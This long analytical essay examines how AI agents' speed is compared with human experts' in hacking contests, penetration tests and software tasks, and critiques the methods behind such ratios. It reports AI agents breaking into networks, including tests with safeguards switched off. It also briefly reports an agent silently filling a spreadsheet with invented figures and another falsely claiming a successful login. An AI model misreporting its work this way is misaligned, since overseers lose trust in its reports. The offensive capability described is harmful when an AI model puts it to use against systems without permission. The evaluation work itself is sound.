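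Parallel copies cause a similar problem when only one side has them. CAI needed 27 hours in total for the eleven machines, and the fastest humans needed 16. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggested that copies running in parallel could finish all eleven within six hours, "much faster" than the best human teams. But the 16 hours are the sum of eleven first solve times, and people can work in parallel too. The longest human time was 6 hours and 16 minutes, and the agent's was 5 hours and 56 minutes. If both sides had a separate worker for each machine, the agent would be about 6% faster. A study can compare equal numbers of workers, or report elapsed time together with total agent-hours and person-hours.

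The cost ratio of 156 has the same weaknesses as the time ratio, plus one more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues priced human time at $48.54 an hour, including hours when probably nobody was working, which puts the human cost of SpookyPass, a very easy puzzle, at about $5,600. For the agent, they counted only the fees for using the models. They left out the cost of human time, although a researcher watched several runs at once and the agent needed human feedback on some challenges.

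The authors' interest in the product is a reason to look closely at their choices, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong. They published the individual times needed to make these corrections, which many studies omit.

### Strangers, insiders and people who fail

METR's human times are more carefully measured than either of these baselines. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, recorded their screens, and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. METR uses the results to measure task difficulty, but anyone comparing an agent's running time with a person's is likely to use them as the human times, and the conventions behind them then affect the speed ratio.

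One convention is to average people's times using the geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the agents' success better. METR estimates in its January note that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, so the geometric mean makes people look somewhat faster. It is a sensible figure for a typical worker, but a company paying for all the hours needs the ordinary average.

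The expert's familiarity with the task matters much more. METR's professionals knew their field but had never seen the code or data. To measure how much this slowed them, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors issues that METR's staff had also solved, from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took the project's maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took staff 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the project could use it. An agent that needs 10 minutes for the first fix is about eight times as fast as the contractor but half as fast as the maintainer.

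A speed ratio on short tasks partly measures reading speed, because newcomers have to read the instructions and agents read far faster than people. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of their recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The newcomer's disadvantage probably shrinks on longer tasks. If an outsider needs 75 minutes to learn a program, a 5-minute repair takes them 80 minutes, or 16 times as long as it takes an insider. A 20-hour project takes them 21 hours and 15 minutes, which is 6% longer. Larger projects require more background knowledge, so the real difference will be bigger than 6%, but a factor of 5 to 18 from short repairs should not be applied to work that lasts weeks.

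Whether to compare an agent with an insider or an outsider depends on the decision. A company that could assign a repair to its own maintainer should compare the agent with that maintainer. An outsider is a better comparison for an attacker breaking into an unfamiliar computer system. Ideally, researchers time both and report who they are. METR also notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its professionals even without inside knowledge.

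Dropping people's failures, as METR does for its task lengths, makes people look faster and the agent slower, whereas most of the other distortions do the opposite. Kwa and colleagues also tried treating people like agents, counting their failures and fitting the same curve. This gave a human 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours on a task. If the 1.5 hours were taken literally, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be eight times that of the experts who supplied the human times. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because their payment scheme rewarded giving up early.

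The true human time lies somewhere between the time for successful attempts alone and the expected time if people restart after failing. If half of the people who try a task fail, and their failures last as long as the successes, the expected time with restarts is twice the time of a successful attempt. If everyone who failed had left for a better-paid task, no correction would be needed. METR said in its January note that its human times would be longer if it used survival analysis and treated failures as censored attempts. This method suits people who ran out of time better than people who quit because they were making no progress, so researchers should record why each attempt ended.

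### Time before, during and after the agent's run

An agent's measured time also depends on the computers that run its model. On the Crucible challenge "whatistheflag", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both succeeded in all ten runs and used nearly the same number of tokens, 9,900 and 9,500 on average. Claude took 4.1 minutes and Gemini took 2.3. Dawson and colleagues don't break these times down, so the difference could come from the speed of the companies' servers, from waiting, or from the programs the agents ran. Server speed can bias a comparison in either direction, and it can change overnight even if the model's abilities don't. Publishing the provider, the date and the number of tokens and steps lets readers adjust for this.

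Waiting for tools usually makes agents look slower. Crucible limits how often anyone may send requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit in 38% of its runs, compared with 16% for Claude. Dawson and colleagues kept these delays in the measured time because real systems have such limits too. Including them is right for estimating how long an attack on such a system takes, but it misleads readers who apply the times to a system without limits, so researchers should report the waiting time separately.

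A comparison can easily leave out the work people do before and during a run, which makes the agent look faster. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes another Dreadnode product, reports that an agent carried out 674 attacks on a Llama model in about three hours, and concludes that such testing now takes hours instead of weeks. The three hours run from the operator's first instruction to the finished findings, which is the right measure for someone waiting for the results. Someone who wants to know how much labour the agent saved also needs to know how many minutes the operator spent giving instructions and reviewing the output. The "weeks" figure should come from timing a person on an equivalent set of tests.

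Familiarity from training data can make an agent look faster than it would be on new work. Almost all of the *AIRTBench* challenges are public, and players often post solutions to public puzzles online. A model that saw a solution during training may only have to recall it, while the human players had to find it. General knowledge of common tricks doesn't create the same problem, since human experts rely on it too. The safest test uses private tasks or tasks written after the model's training ended. Such tasks are scarce. The issues from METR's own project met this condition, but there were only five.

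Finally, a comparison can mislead if the clock stops before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Crucible checks every submitted string automatically, so wrong answers take almost no time to reject. The agents submitted 73,182 of them, including 803 in a single run. Claude submitted 9,660 wrong answers and solved a challenge 328 times, or about 29 wrong answers per success. If a person needed a minute to reject each one, checking would take about half an hour per success, while most of Claude's solve times were under ten minutes. A comparison that stops the clock at the agent's first plausible answer leaves out this checking time. For both agents and humans, the clock should stop when a person or an automatic check has confirmed a correct result.

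### What a speed comparison should report

Readers can check a speed ratio, and correct it where necessary, if the study reports:

- when each clock started and stopped, with wall-clock time and active time for both sides;
- who the people were, how well they knew the task, what they earned for success and speed, and how many tried;
- the success rate on each task and the length of every attempt, including failed and censored ones, for agents and people;
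- the median, mean and fastest human time, and the speed ratio for each task as well as the total;
- the number of copies or people working in parallel, and every model and scaffold tried;
- the model version, its provider, the date, and the time spent waiting for tools;
- the minutes people spent on set-up, help and checking;
- how the evaluators confirmed correct results, and how many false ones they had to reject;
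- whether solutions were public before the model's training ended;
- any financial interest the evaluators have in the agent.

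## How fast are AI agents in security tests?

Live contests avoid some of the worst problems in these comparisons. Everyone receives the same new challenges at the same moment, so human solve times can't include months when nobody was working on a challenge, and no model can have learned the solutions in training. Rankings and prizes also give people a reason to work quickly.

### Level with the best human teams

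Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a contest that their organisation, Palisade Research, held with Hack The Box in March 2025. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Hack The Box's own account, *AI vs Human* (2025), counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19.

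The competition ranked teams by the number of challenges they solved and broke ties by speed. According to Hack The Box, nineteen human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI, the scaffold from Alias Robotics, finished 20th, so it was the fastest of the teams that solved 19. This result is a useful check on the 11-fold speed advantage that Alias Robotics had calculated from first solve times. CAI was about as fast as the best human teams when they raced at the same time.

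Petrov and Volkov found the same for the leading agents as a group. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, their chart compares the median of the top three agents with the median of the top ten human teams. The two lines stay close together, and both approach 20 challenges after about two hours. The human group is much more selective, because it includes ten of 152 teams, while the AI group includes three of seven agents. Most of the agents were ahead of most human teams.

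Petrov and Volkov had considered speed one of AI's main advantages, so they asked the human teams how they had kept up. The players credited their long experience in such contests, which had made them familiar with the standard techniques the challenges required. One said he played for "a couple of internationally-ranked teams". METR's own staff had a similar advantage over outside contractors. Many of the top teams also had five members, though the team that came second had only two.

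The design favoured the agents in some ways. Palisade chose challenges that agents could solve without contacting other machines, and set the difficulty so that one of its older agents would solve about half. The recorded times also excluded preparation. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours building their scaffold, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and solved as many challenges.

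Anthropic entered its AI model, Claude, in the same contest but started it 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house that day. Claude solved 19 challenges and finished 30th of 161 teams, fourth among the AI teams. When Anthropic replotted the results as if Claude had started on time, Claude placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. For roughly the first 17 minutes after starting, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team.

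The official ranking includes the 32-minute delay, and the corrected one counts only the time after Claude started. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges in parallel, so neither ranking shows how fast a single copy is.

### Quick solves and long plateaus

A week later, agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with external machines, which Palisade's scaffolds were not built to do.

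CAI also ranked low because it ran for only part of the competition. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they switched the agent off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, and that other teams overtook it during the remaining days. The final ranking therefore compares three hours of work by an agent with several days of work by people. It doesn't show whether CAI would have solved more challenges with more time, because all its unfinished attempts are censored.

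These results are the basis of the widely repeated claim that agents can solve security problems that take top human teams 78 minutes. Petrov and Volkov applied METR's time-horizon method to the contest and estimated that agents have a 50% chance of solving problems that take the top 1% of human teams 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes. The paper's summary rounds this to about an hour and attributes it to a median participant, although the chart it refers to uses the top 1%. The estimate varied with the choice of human teams but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

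The 78-minute horizon measures the difficulty of the challenges, not the agents' speed, and it could be too long or too short. A human team's clock started when the team first opened a challenge's files or launched its server, and stopped when the team submitted the answer. If a team downloaded everything at the start and then worked through the list, its recorded times for later challenges would include time spent on earlier ones, which would make the horizon too long. CAI's early stop and the limitations of Palisade's scaffolds would make it too short.

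Anthropic's other entries suggest what might have happened if CAI had continued. In an invitation-only contest that Airbnb held in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within 60 minutes and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more, and it finished 39th of about 180 teams. The median time for the 13 early solves is under an hour, but the median for all 30 challenges is the time of the fifteenth solve, which came during those two days.

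Claude solved nothing at two of the most difficult contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON competition. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF didn't solve anything either. Anthropic concludes that when Claude can solve a challenge, it is at least as fast as elite human teams. This conclusion covers only the challenges Claude solved, and in its 2025 entries it solved few of the hardest ones.

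Claude's speed also depended on how people connected it to its tools. In PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher copied information about the challenges into a chat window. It was far more effective once it could directly use a computer with standard security tools.

### An industrial contest with human help

In October 2025, CAI entered a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, a company that secures industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids and factories. More than 1,000 teams competed on 34 challenges. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.42 hours. The fastest human team, Adamastor, got there 9.8 minutes later. CAI led during hours seven and eight but finished sixth.

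The paper's summary reports that CAI earned 37% more points per hour than the average of the top five human teams. Much of this advantage comes from including hxteam, which took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points but finished second. Without hxteam, CAI's advantage over the other four teams is about 18%, and its advantage over Adamastor alone is 3%. The result also depends on which milestone is used.

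| Team | Final place | Hours to 5,000 points | Hours to 10,000 | Hours to 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 1 | 1.68 | 7.47 | 9.28 |
| hxteam | 2 | 4.43 | 20.37 | 29.52 |
| OTóż.to | 3 | 1.65 | 7.13 | 24.64 |
| Adamastor | 4 | 2.26 | 5.59 | 23.53 |
| TugaPwners | 5 | 2.11 | 5.84 | 24.27 |
| CAI | 6 | 3.45 | 5.42 | 8.57 |

CAI took about twice as long as the fastest human teams to reach 5,000 points, partly because people had to fetch each challenge for the agent, submit its answers and occasionally give it hints. This added a lot of time on the many short challenges at the start. On one challenge, CAI found the answer within about 90 seconds and then spent several minutes on extra checks. The contest server recorded the answer after 6 minutes and 38 seconds, once a person had submitted it.

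CAI's lead at the later milestones may not be real. The agent took every official hint available, and each carried a point deduction that the published scores leave out. CAI was gaining about 1,900 points an hour around the time it passed 10,000, so its ten-minute lead would disappear if it had lost about 300 more points to hints than Adamastor had. The margin is even smaller at 15,000, because CAI stayed at 15,100 points from hour ten until at least hour 13. The deductions seem to have affected the final ranking, since Adamastor and TugaPwners both ranked above CAI even though they reached the same listed total of 18,900 points later.

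Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paused CAI after 24 hours, which they describe as a planned limit. It had solved nothing since hour 20. Two challenges remained, one that no team solved and one that only the top three teams solved, and CAI had already tried both, so it might not have won the contest even if it had continued. The data support the more modest claim that an agent with some human help worked at about the pace of the best human teams for most of a day.

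The same developers entered CAI in Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest, on day 51. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours, compared with 31 to 54 days for the leading human teams. The human times are calendar days, and people could play on free evenings. The 80-hour estimate assumes that CAI would have kept solving challenges at the same rate, which it did not do at Dragos.

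### ARTEMIS on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task closer to professional work than a CTF. A penetration tester breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The target was a university's computer science network with about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices), which people were using at the time.

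Ten security professionals took part for a flat fee of $2,000 each. They had access for four days and did about ten hours of active work. Lin and colleagues compared them with several existing agents and with ARTEMIS, their own scaffold. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent plans the work and starts sub-agents to investigate individual targets, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted, to match the human working time. The score for each valid finding combined its severity with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

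| Participant | Time counted | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | about 10 hours | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 10 hours | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | about 10 hours | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 10 hours | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | about 10 hours | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
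| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | under 2 hours | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and the version that used only GPT-5 beat five. The winner had a head start because they had studied the network from outside before receiving the computer on which the recorded work began.

Since everyone had about the same amount of time, the study measures throughput and quality, not the time to a single result. The professionals averaged about seven valid findings each, and the better version of ARTEMIS had nine, so it found roughly 30% more per hour. It did so by working in parallel, as ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and 2.82 on average. If that average also applies to the better version, it used about 28 sub-agent hours for its nine findings, or roughly three hours each, while a professional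 needed about an hour and a half. This estimate is rough because Lin and colleagues averaged over the supervisor's steps, not minutes, but it suggests that a single sub-agent was slower than a person.

The human testers submitted findings throughout their ten hours, while ARTEMIS typically left longer gaps between submissions. Lin and colleagues regard the gaps as a sign that the agent could sustain long pieces of work, but one would also expect them from an agent that finds things more slowly. ARTEMIS was still producing valid findings late in the test, unlike the simpler agents.

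Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. The professionals' ten hours were at least 30 times as long as Codex's run, but this ratio doesn't measure how much faster Codex found weaknesses, because it stopped with many still unfound. It had found four valid ones, mostly of the kind an automatic scanner can detect. The weaknesses it missed have no solution time, and a survival analysis would count them as unfound until the end of the ten hours.

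Although Codex stopped early, its results are some evidence of speed. It produced four valid findings in 20 minutes, a much higher rate than any professional managed over the whole test, and its score almost equalled that of the professional ranked just above it. Codex was very quick at shallow work, but its speed at deeper work is unknown because it didn't attempt any.

ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the professionals. Five of the GPT-5 version's eleven submissions were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The ten-hour comparison leaves out the time someone needs to check and reject such reports.

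Much of the difference between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from the tools they used. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a web interface, but ARTEMIS, which struggled with graphical interfaces, missed it. On another server with outdated encryption, the professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load the page, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one at least once in attempts limited to two hours. It therefore seems to have had more trouble noticing the right target than carrying out the attack.

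The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so real attackers would have faced more resistance. The test was also shorter than the usual one to two weeks. With more time, the professionals might have found more as they learned the network, and gained on the agents. Because the test included only ten professionals and one run of each ARTEMIS version, the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat.

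### When the human side also uses AI

A later study gave agents and people the same 17 new challenges, but let the people use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest on a university campus in which 41 of the 95 players were given access to an AI assistant. Meanwhile, the researchers ran four autonomous agents, each with three different Claude models, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge within a cost limit. The best agent solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

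Tang and colleagues report that this agent needed roughly four hours, and that an advanced agent needs only about a fifth of the human teams' time. They calculated an agent's time by adding up the time it spent on each challenge in sequence, including failed attempts. However, the average times they list for this agent add up to almost 15 hours over all 17 challenges. Most of the other 11 hours probably went to the unsolved challenges that came after its last success in the sequence. A team in a live contest wouldn't know in advance which challenges to leave until last.

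The second-best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides stronger evidence. It scored 4,600 points, enough for third place. Its listed times for all 17 challenges, including those it failed, total 3.9 hours, about a sixth of the human teams' 24 hours. But those 24 hours included meals and perhaps sleep, and each team had several people working at once, so the ratio compares how soon a complete set of results was ready, not how fast each side worked.

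After the contest, the developers of the best agent had it retry its five unsolved challenges with occasional hints and practical help. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, higher than any human team's. In one case the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and a person directed it to read the program's code instead. A few minutes of human attention can evidently save an agent hours of useless work, but the study does not report how long the guided attempts took.

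Hack The Box's 2026 publications also concern people working with AI, so their speed figures don't apply to autonomous agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* analyses NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025 in which 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams were 43% faster overall by median solve time, and about 4.1 times as fast among the top 5% of each group. But the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

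The factor of 4.1 is based on only six teams (5% of 120). The overall figure is also disputed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average, and IT Brief reports that lower-ranked ones were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. A group can be faster by median but slower by mean if some of its teams are very slow, which may explain the conflict.

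The comparison of solve times probably understates how much AI assistance helped. Hack The Box timed only the teams that solved a challenge, and AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. If AI enables a weak team to solve a challenge slowly, that slow time enters the AI group's median, while a similar team without AI fails and is left out of the comparison.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds data from its annual contest for company security teams. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start of the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. AI agents had accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026. But the challenges, the competitors and their other tools had also changed, and Hack The Box says the data can't isolate a single cause. The clock also started with the event rather than with each challenge, so a team that attempted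 more challenges on the first day would lower the median without working any faster.

AI assistance doesn't always make beginners fast. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an agent on five CTF tasks and was slower than the average human player on three of them. One task took the novice seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8, partly because the agent couldn't operate a debugging tool and the novice had to do a calculation by hand. Newer agents may have changed this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people using chatbots from August 2025 found the harder CTF tasks very difficult even with eight hours to work on them, but that users without security expertise can now solve all of those tasks with agents.

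### Newer models and estimated human hours

All the agents in the contests and in ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Much of the public evidence on newer models comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its tests are harder, but the human times for them are often estimates.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a set of 95 CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for one reverse-engineering task. AISI said that a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, which would make GPT-5.5 about 69 times as fast. It is unclear from the wording whether the 12 hours were measured or estimated.

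The agent's time may also need a correction for retries. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the hardest level. If that rate held for this task and failures lasted as long as successes, the expected time would be 14.5 minutes and the ratio about 50. The expert would match the agent only if the true human time were about a quarter of an hour instead of 12 hours, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.5 was almost certainly much faster on this task, but a single task that AISI chose to highlight is weak evidence of the typical ratio.

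AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI estimate of 14 hours for the same range. Using 20 hours instead of 14 raises the ratio of human time to agent time by more than 40%, even though the agent and the network are the same.

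GPT-5.5 completed this range in two of ten attempts, and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Calculating a speed ratio from these pass rates would also require the agents' running times. The range had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a measured time would be a lower limit on the time needed on a well-defended network.

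AISI's time horizons also rely partly on estimated human times. AISI calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Experts estimated the human times for some of the tasks used in this calculation without anyone doing them, and AISI warns that these estimates could be too high or too low. A higher token limit would give a longer horizon.

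The most recent result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), which describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict such behaviour in the public versions.

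GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its times need no correction for failures, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. But the five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, and a typical run took longer. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Antipov contrasts this time with five months of work on the secured network, but those months appear to be the time people spent building the range. Calculating a speed ratio between the model and human experts would require timing the experts as they attacked the same network.

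## How fast are AI agents at software work?

Speed at software work can mean how quickly an agent finishes a task by itself, or how much sooner a person finishes with an agent's help. The two can be very different, since an agent may write a program in two minutes that its user then spends an hour checking and repairing. Agents working alone have been several times faster than people at some kinds of computer work and many times slower at others. In the best-known trial of developers working with AI, using it slowed them down.

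### Agents working alone

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of people and agents doing the same 16 tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and building a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software they liked. They also ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the OpenHands scaffold with two different models. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times as fast. This fits METR's general statement that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

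The agents were probably fast because they wrote programs for nearly everything. Wang and colleagues put the agents' rate of program use at 93.8%, and it stayed high even for slides and logos, which people made using menus and windows. A program that fills a whole spreadsheet replaces hundreds of clicks and keystrokes.

The agents were faster partly because they did less work. Two of the three freelancers who built the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's page worked only on laptops. The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with invented amounts without saying so.

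Retries alone wouldn't erase the agents' speed advantage. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, an agent that is 8.5 times as fast per attempt falls behind only if its success rate is less than about an eighth of the person's. The invented bills are a bigger problem, because someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the originals to know whether a retry is needed.

Agents that work through the screen have been much slower. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats the cycle. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, studied two such agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in desktop programs. They report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person under 30 seconds. Creating a user account with restricted access took one agent over 40 minutes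 and the other almost twice as long.

Screenshots and actions such as clicks together used about 3% of one agent's time and 1% of the other's. Most of the rest went to calls to large models, which planned each step and then judged the plan or its result. Each call included the history of all previous steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the minimum a person would need, which Abhyankar and colleagues worked out for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks.

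Computer-use agents have become much faster since then. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed newer agents on identical virtual machines, from when the agent received its instructions until it finished or reached a limit. On 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and averaged 90 seconds per task, including tasks it failed. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote that OSWorld tasks typically take people a few minutes, so the newest agents may now be at least as fast as people. Confirming this would require timing people on the same 50 tasks.

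Measurements of agents' speed are less consistent for longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% on 52 of these tasks and took about 15 minutes per task. OpenAI reported a similar score for the same model, 72.6%, but its time, based on simulated response delays, was roughly 40 minutes per task.

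Aggarwal and colleagues also changed one part of an agent's setup at a time.

| Agent | Change | Seconds per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Medium instead of low reasoning effort | 492 → 268 | 33.6% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium instead of low reasoning effort | 127 → 250 | 91.6% → 91.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One action per reply instead of several | 127 → 183 | 91.6% → 91.6% |
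| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex scaffold instead of a simpler one | 74 → 145 | 61.8% → 75.6% |

More reasoning made the first agent faster by reducing its average number of steps from 56 to 32.5. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Faster screenshots made GPT-6 Astra slower because it sometimes received an image before the program had finished redrawing its window, then spent several seconds asking for another. Its average task time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds, even though the computer's processing time fell by more than 12 seconds.

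### Contests with a fixed clock

Programming contests give people and AI systems the same new problems, and an automatic judge checks each program. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each team of three students had five hours and one computer to solve 12 problems. Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.5, which started ten minutes after the teams, solved eight problems within 45 minutes and ten within three hours. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 within the five hours, one more than the best human team.

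These results are good evidence that AI systems could finish a set of hard, well-defined problems about as soon as the best student teams, but weaker evidence of how long a single problem takes. The contest clock starts for all the problems at once, so a program accepted at minute 200 may have taken 20 or 200 minutes to write. An AI system can work on every problem in parallel, using as much computing power as its developer provides.

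Other contests set only a time limit. In the optimisation final of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, contestants had ten hours to improve a program for one problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's agent came second. Since everyone could keep improving their program until the end, the ranking reflects the quality of their programs after ten hours. Measuring time-to-solution would require choosing a target score and finding out when each contestant first reached it.

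### Developers working with AI

Most software work isn't scored automatically, and a change has to fit into a large program that other people maintain. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance under these conditions in a randomised trial at METR. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

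When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that code reviewers requested. The measure is therefore close to the active time needed to get a result accepted.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

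Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, while waiting took only 4%, so a faster model would have helped little. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Familiarity had also made METR's own staff much faster than outside contractors. Someone who already knows where a bug is gains less from an assistant that has to search for it. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

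Speed may also depend on how much of a task a person hands over to AI. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on about three people. Only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers' recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task. The people who did so may also have been less skilled to begin with.

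### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

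METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 40% of the time overall. If the developer keeps the five faster tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes the same problem, to some extent, in the first trial, where its author held back tasks that seemed too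 important or daunting to do without AI.

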